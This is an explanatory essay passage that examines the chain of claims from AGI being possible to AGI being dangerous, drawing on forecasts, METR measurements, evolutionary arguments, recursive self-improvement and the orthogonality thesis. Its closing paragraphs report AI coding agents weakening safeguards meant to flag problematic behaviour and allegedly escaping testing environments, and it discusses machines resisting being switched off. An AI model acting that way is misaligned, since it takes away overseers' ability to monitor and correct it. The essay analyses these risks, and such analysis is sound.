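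### The counting horse

In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring AI's intelligence, which she calls a form of "alien intelligence" that works by non-human means. This problem would remain even if every test were clean. She recommends borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, because they also have to find out what a mind can do without taking its responses at face value.

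As a warning, she gives the example of Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. A psychologist noticed that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had been watching for a slight change in the questioner's posture when the taps reached the right number, so he could answer correctly only when someone who knew the answer was there to watch.

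Nobody who posed the Unique Games problem knew the answer, so the proof passes the check that Hans failed. Mitchell's advice matters more for everyday abilities. If a model answers medical questions well, testers should change the wording, remove the clues and see whether the answers hold up, as Liu and Ding did with Centaur. Premise 5 still depends on performance, but one good score is weak evidence of how a system will perform when conditions change.

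### What a passing machine would prove

Astra runs on ordinary computers, so it is certainly an algorithm in the sense used here. If it or any other program meets a human-level definition of general intelligence, that is enough to show that a machine can meet that definition, without an argument from physics or neurons. Anyone who accepts Chen's criterion and his evidence already has such an example. The argument is still needed to show that a machine could in principle meet OpenAI's charter definition. The failures of current models don't refute that argument, since a better algorithm may exist.

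A machine that passed would also support premise 1 for the tasks it had mastered, because the premise is only about performance. It would not show that the brain implements an algorithm, let alone the same one as the machine. There is some evidence that the brain works differently. People who lose their language through brain damage can often still do mathematics and play chess, whereas according to Agüera y Arcas, language and reasoning cannot be cleanly separated in language models.

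## From "possible" to "soon" and "dangerous": the premises still needed

Deutsch wrote in his 2012 essay that Turing's idea of a computer that can do whatever a brain does had divided people into two camps, one insisting that AGI was impossible and the other that it was imminent. *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes him as saying, "Both were mistaken." He thought the first camp had misunderstood physics and the second had wrongly assumed that ordinary programming techniques would be enough.

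Another of Deutsch's remarks is harder to defend now than when he wrote it. In the Oxford Martin School version, he writes that the field of AGI "has made no progress whatever" in six decades. One reader in the LessWrong discussion disagreed, citing networks that reason with probabilities. In 2019 Deutsch still held that no AI could imitate unfamiliar complex behaviour the way the ancestors of *Homo sapiens* could.

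By late 2026, machines had proved the Unique Games Conjecture and worked out how to play unfamiliar games without instructions. Deutsch takes general intelligence to mean creating explanations and choosing one's own problems, and he could reply that machines still do neither. But it is hard to call this no progress at all unless all of it leads away from the goal, which nobody has shown.

### Six separate claims

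People often go from "AGI is possible" to "AGI is dangerous" in a sentence or two. The full chain has at least six claims:

1. AGI is possible in principle.
2. People can build it with methods they already know.
3. They will do so soon, say within ten years.
4. Machines will then go well beyond human level.
5. Those machines will change the world within a few years.
6. The change will do serious harm.

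Suppose Ana and Ben both think it 98 per cent likely that AGI is possible. For each later claim, they estimate how likely it is if all the earlier ones are true. Here are some invented estimates:

| Claim | Ana's estimate | Ana's running total | Ben's estimate | Ben's running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Buildable by known methods | 70% | 69% | 90% | 88% |
| Soon | 60% | 41% | 90% | 79% |
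| Beyond human level | 70% | 29% | 90% | 71% |
| Changes the world quickly | 40% | 12% | 80% | 57% |
| Does serious harm | 30% | 3.5% | 70% | 40% |

We get each running total by multiplying the one above it by the new estimate. Ana and Ben agree completely about whether AGI is possible, but Ben's estimate of the probability that the chain ends in serious harm is more than eleven times Ana's.

The reverse inference is just as weak, so doubting that AGI will be a disaster gives Ana and Ben little reason to doubt that it is possible. Suppose Ana learned that this chain of events would not end in harm. Out of 1,000 equally likely futures, she had expected the chain to end in harm in about 35 and AGI to be impossible in 20. Ruling out the 35 leaves 965, including those 20, so her confidence that AGI is possible falls from 98 per cent to 97.9. Ben's would fall only to 96.7.

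The totals cover only harm that comes by this route. AI below human level can also do harm, and a change that takes decades can be as bad as one that takes years.

### Whether known methods are enough

Deutsch thought they were not. *Creative blocks*, another LessWrong discussion, quotes his claim that what distinguishes human brains cannot be specified the way other features of programs can. The argument would also fail at this step if van Rooij's intractability claim were correct.

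Modern training avoids part of Deutsch's objection, because nobody has to specify how a system should think. In reinforcement learning, for example, engineers only need a way to recognise successful solutions to a problem. The program tries many solutions, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones.

The writer Benjamin Todd argued in 2025 that four sources of AI progress would keep working through 2028: training on large amounts of text, reinforcement learning, letting models think for longer, and building better programs around them. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he says all four have kept working so far.

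The harder problem is work in which success is difficult to recognise. A computer can check a proof in Lean, but finding out whether a new research direction was good may take years. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested models on this kind of work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. They asked the models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

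Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a similar result in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They gave AI agents open-ended research to do, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between performance on tasks with checkable results and on open-ended ones.

Known methods have been enough for some very difficult intellectual work. Whether they are enough for general intelligence depends on how much of a person's ability resembles choosing which theorem is worth proving, rather than proving it. Better training may close the gap, but METR's results are a reason not to assume it will.

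### Evolution as a search

Chalmers's point that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight is also relevant to when AGI might arrive. Evolution varies organisms and keeps those that reproduce. A computer can run the same kind of search, so one way to build AGI would be to repeat evolution in software.

Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman estimated in 2012 that matching the computation behind the evolution of intelligence would take more than a century of Moore's Law, according to *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, an entry on the Alignment Forum. Moore's Law is the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years, so a century of it would mean about 50 doublings, or an increase of about a million billion times.

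Engineers could take shortcuts that evolution couldn't. Much of natural selection acted on immune systems, teeth and camouflage, and it favored intelligence only when intelligence helped an animal reproduce. But nobody knows how much time those shortcuts would save.

Bostrom and Shulman also identified a more basic weakness. Suppose there are a billion billion planets like the early Earth, and intelligence might evolve on one in ten of them or one in a billion. Either way, everyone who wonders how easily intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did, so we can't infer much from the fact that it evolved here. If the true figure is one in a billion, a computer that replayed Earth's history would almost certainly produce nothing intelligent.

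This is called an observation selection effect. It weakens the inference from our own existence, but other evidence from Earth's history can partly avoid it.

One such kind of evidence is timing. Suppose intelligence required several very unlikely steps, and consider only the planets where all of them happened before the planet became uninhabitable. On average, the steps divide the habitable period into equal parts, in the way that random points dropped on a line do. With *n* steps in a period of length *T*, the expected time left at the end is

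*T* / (*n* + 1)

Earth may be habitable for a total of about 5 billion years, with roughly 1 billion left. That is about how much time we would expect to remain if the path to intelligent life included four very unlikely steps. With 49 such steps, we would expect only about 100 million years. The timing therefore fits a few steps better than dozens, though one planet is a small sample. Some of the steps, such as the origin of life, may also have come before brains existed, and engineers don't have to repeat those.

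Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability, also provides evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. Octopuses solve problems well, although their last common ancestor with humans lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system. Our own existence did not guarantee that clever octopuses would exist, so they suggest that getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal is not extremely improbable. They are much weaker evidence about the step from clever animals to people, because only one surviving species has taken it.

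None of this shows when AGI might arrive. The leading systems of 2026 learn from human text and from problems with checkable answers, so they start with material that took evolution and human culture a very long time to produce. Their own record is better evidence about timing.

### What forecasters expected

In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts and concluded that nearly everyone had underestimated how fast AI would progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting political events, and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months generally took six to eighteen months.

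Some of the forecasts concern METR's "time horizon". METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 80 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

| Forecast | What forecasters expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
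| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80 per cent time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

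The last forecast was off by 28 years. Todd had given it only a 7 per cent chance of happening by December 2027. He says he also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. If scores double at a steady rate, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent takes as long as a rise from 10 to 20, so a low score can become a high one surprisingly soon.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a similar account of her own forecasts. In January 2026 she guessed that the longest 50 per cent time horizon would reach 24 hours by December. By early March, METR's estimate for a new Claude model was already about 12 hours, up from about 5 for its predecessor. The 95 per cent confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had too few very long tasks to measure such a model well.

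The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. But if the human times were wrong by as much as different people's times vary, the horizons would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

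Some forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in 2025, described machines taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), from the scenario's own team, estimated that progress on its measurable predictions had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They raised the estimate to about 75 per cent in July.

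The record is a good reason to distrust the argument that AGI must be far off because progress is always slower than enthusiasts expect. It is weaker evidence that AGI is near. Forecasting contests include many questions about benchmarks and revenue because these are easy to score, and someone can answer them well without knowing what general intelligence requires. Earlier enthusiasts were also badly wrong. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

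### Agents doing research at OpenAI

Figures from real work avoid some of these problems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

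Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but 25 per cent when writing the code that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI also warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they learned which ones suit agents, the success rate would have risen even with the same models.

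The researchers evidently find the agents useful. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would have given up 40 per cent of their team's headcount to keep access to the best agents for three months. In interviews, though, researchers complained about the agents' judgment. They credited people with the main GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate important insights for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

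Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the same data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He estimates that, for the same models, the 80 per cent time horizon implied by benchmarks is 33 times the one implied by OpenAI's internal work and 41 times the one implied by Google's. At a ratio of 33, a benchmark horizon of a full working day corresponds to an internal horizon of about a quarter of an hour. He also finds that the internal horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicted.

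This is a serious objection to reading a benchmark horizon as a description of ordinary work, but it is less clear how much it counts against AGI arriving soon. Some of the tasks that researchers delegate may be impossible, and if a quarter of them were, no agent could reach 80 per cent. We would also need to know how often a person would succeed with the same brief and nobody to ask. Even if the success rate is much lower than benchmarks suggest, success on the longer tasks more than doubled in seven months. That is evidence of fast progress unless changes in delegation explain nearly all of the increase.

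### The physical cost of computing

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who works on making AI models run efficiently, argued in December 2025 that AGI will not happen because computing is physical. Chips spend much of their time and energy moving data, not doing arithmetic. A small memory can sit next to the circuits that use it, but a large one has to be farther away, which makes it slower. This limits how fast a machine can combine a lot of information.

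Dettmers thinks that AI chips' performance per dollar stopped improving in the usual way around 2018. Later gains came largely from one-time changes. For example, storing each number in 8 bits instead of 16 lets a chip handle about twice as many numbers at a time, and using 4 bits doubles that again. Only two more halvings are possible, to 2 bits and then to 1. Each equal improvement in a model also takes several times more computing than the one before. In late 2025 he expected scaling to remain worthwhile for only another year or two.

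His argument is strongest against people who simply extend a curve. A trend that depends on exponentially growing resources will stop if the resources stop growing, however steady it has been. Todd's review found no slowdown by October 2026, but Dettmers's deadline had not yet passed.

Physical limits also cannot rule out human-level thinking, because the brain does it on about 20 watts. They could still mean that today's chips and methods are a bad way to get there. Dettmers also requires AGI to do physical work at a reasonable cost, and data for training robots is expensive to collect. That part of his case does not apply if AGI means only matching people at mental tasks, as it does in most of the definitions.

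### From human level to beyond

Chalmers argues that human-level AI would probably lead to more intelligent AI, because people would probably build it by an "extendible" method, meaning one they can improve to get more intelligent results. Having children is not extendible, because parents who produce a human intelligence do not learn from it how to produce a greater one. Training a neural network seems extendible, since engineers can usually make the network larger or train it for longer.

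A machine somewhat better than people at everything would also be better at designing AI. It could therefore design a machine better than itself, which could design a still better one. Chalmers must also assume that each increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent machines.

Suppose each generation of machines is 10 per cent better than the last. After 25 generations, the machines are almost 11 times as good as the first. But if improvements get harder to find, so that the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, the machines keep improving forever but never get more than about 21 per cent better than the first. Self-improvement could produce either result, so the argument depends on which pattern is closer to the truth.

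Even without better designs, machines would have some advantages over people. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, notes that software is easy to copy and edit, and runs faster on faster hardware. If a company had a program as good as one excellent researcher, running 100 copies at ten times human speed would give it 1,000 researcher-years of thinking every year. Progress might not be 1,000 times faster, because the copies might all have the same ideas or have to wait for the same experiment. Even if Deutsch is right that machines could not surpass us as we surpass insects, they could still have this kind of superiority, because it does not require any thought that a human could never have.

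In November 2026, METR provided some evidence about the feedback loop by assessing how much AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. Benchmark results on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Rundown AI reports that METR judged AI assistance to be the probable cause of most of the increase. AP (2026) said that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but faster gains on clearly defined tasks may not mean that everything else is improving at that rate.

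Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the assessment was not a controlled experiment and that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other AI developers.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the METR report strongly supports the conclusion that AI will soon automate all AI research. He thinks it only moderately supports the further conclusion that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. For that to happen without more computing hardware, better models must do much more research work, the extra work must speed up research as a whole, and faster research must lead to sufficiently better models.

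Davidson was impressed by how much work recent models contribute, but he is less sure that extra work will keep speeding up research. AI has already roughly doubled the pace of research without a shortage of computing power for experiments, which he thinks rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. A shortage could still appear later, especially if important discoveries show up only in larger training runs. He calls an explosion "far from inevitable".

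Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, doubts that ever greater intelligence would bring ever greater power. In a 2022 essay, he and Ben Edelman argued that the world is too unpredictable for greater intelligence to keep improving long-range planning. People who use AI for short, well-defined jobs might therefore be able to compete with an AI that has long-term plans.

The chaotic formula 4*x*(1 − *x*), applied repeatedly, illustrates his point, because measuring the starting value a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about ten steps. A superintelligent forecaster would face the same limit, which is a good reason to doubt that a machine could plan the next century like a chess game. But much of what would make superhuman machines powerful, such as designing drugs or finding flaws in software, doesn't require distant forecasts.

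### How quickly the world would change

A very capable machine can have little effect on society if people are slow to use it. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to transform society and its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of the transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the technology does.

Their main example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and risks to patients. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, three for discovery and seven for trials. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the total falls only to 7.3 years, and even instant discovery would leave the seven years of trials.

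Kapoor and colleagues do not treat the seven years as fixed. They ask whether computer simulations could replace some tests and how regulators could work faster. They also mention resistance to self-driving cars despite evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers, so they do not regard every delay as sensible. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" technologies despite their enormous effects.

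The record so far fits their view fairly well. In October 2026 Todd found no large effects on economic output or employment, as he and most other forecasters had expected. This was despite AI having solved problems that researchers thought would take decades. By one measure, though, adoption was faster than expected. Most forecasters thought that AI would assist with 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7 per cent.

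People who expect a faster change reply that a superintelligent machine would get around the obstacles, perhaps by designing better trials, persuading regulators or running factories without human staff. This is possible, but it assumes that machines will be far beyond human level and that people will let them act. The slow pace of clinical trials is not evidence against superintelligence, though, because a machine could be far more intelligent than any doctor and still have to wait for the patients' results.

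Software can change much faster than medicine, because it can reach millions of people in a day with no equivalent of a clinical trial. A change limited to software could still be very large and do harm before most institutions had adapted to it.

### An algorithm can have any goal

Even if a person is an algorithm, or a machine could match one, we still don't know what the machine would try to do. For example, a chess program examines possible moves, scores the resulting positions, and picks the move that leads to the highest score. If someone puts a minus sign in front of the score, the program uses the same skill to lose as quickly as it can.

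Bostrom generalised this in 2012 as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. It is called "orthogonal" because intelligence and goals can vary independently, like the two axes of a graph. If the thesis is right, a sufficiently intelligent machine would not automatically become kind.

If machines can have any goal, they can have good ones, so the possibility of bad goals does not show that machines will have them. Which goals a machine ends up with depends on how people build and train it. A stronger case for danger adds that many different goals lead to some of the same intermediate goals. A machine with the goal of proving theorems and one with the goal of making money could both use more computers, and neither could finish if somebody switched it off. If so, developers would need to do more than avoid obviously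 harmful goals.

The thesis concerns what is possible, so it cannot settle whether a particular system would be dangerous. A machine might have no lasting goals of its own, or might pursue its goals only within limits that people set. To be dangerous, it would also need enough access and skill to do serious damage before anyone stopped it.

Deutsch, by contrast, thinks an AGI would be a person, because anything that can create explanations is a person, whatever it is made of. An AGI could then criticise its own aims, as people can, and forcing it to keep the aims its makers chose would be a kind of slavery. In his view, a society should deal with dangerous AGIs much as it deals with dangerous humans, through argument, education and law.

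He argues that AGIs would not be uniquely dangerous, though he does not claim that they would all be good, since not all people are. Some worry that AGIs could keep moving to faster hardware. He replies that the same technology would speed up human thought.

That reply requires the two to happen at about the same time, and moving a program to a faster computer is much easier than adding a computer to a brain. A person who turns to crime also cannot make 10,000 copies of himself overnight, as a program might. So even if Deutsch is right about personhood, the institutions that restrain people might need major changes to work on machines. His view also applies only to machines that create explanations in his sense. A system without this ability could still be very good at breaking into computers, and it would be unable to reconsider whether it should.

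Some evidence about present systems doesn't depend on settling these questions. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported on 20 October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. The outlet also reports that California sued the company in November over at least 80 incidents in which agents allegedly escaped their testing environments.

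Some people close to the technology take such risks seriously. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

The incidents make it harder to argue that machines will do only what their developers intend. An agent may remove a safeguard just because it blocks a task, which does not require superintelligence or even a lasting goal of escaping control. The harm a more capable agent could do in the same situation depends on what it can access and whether the people responsible notice in time.
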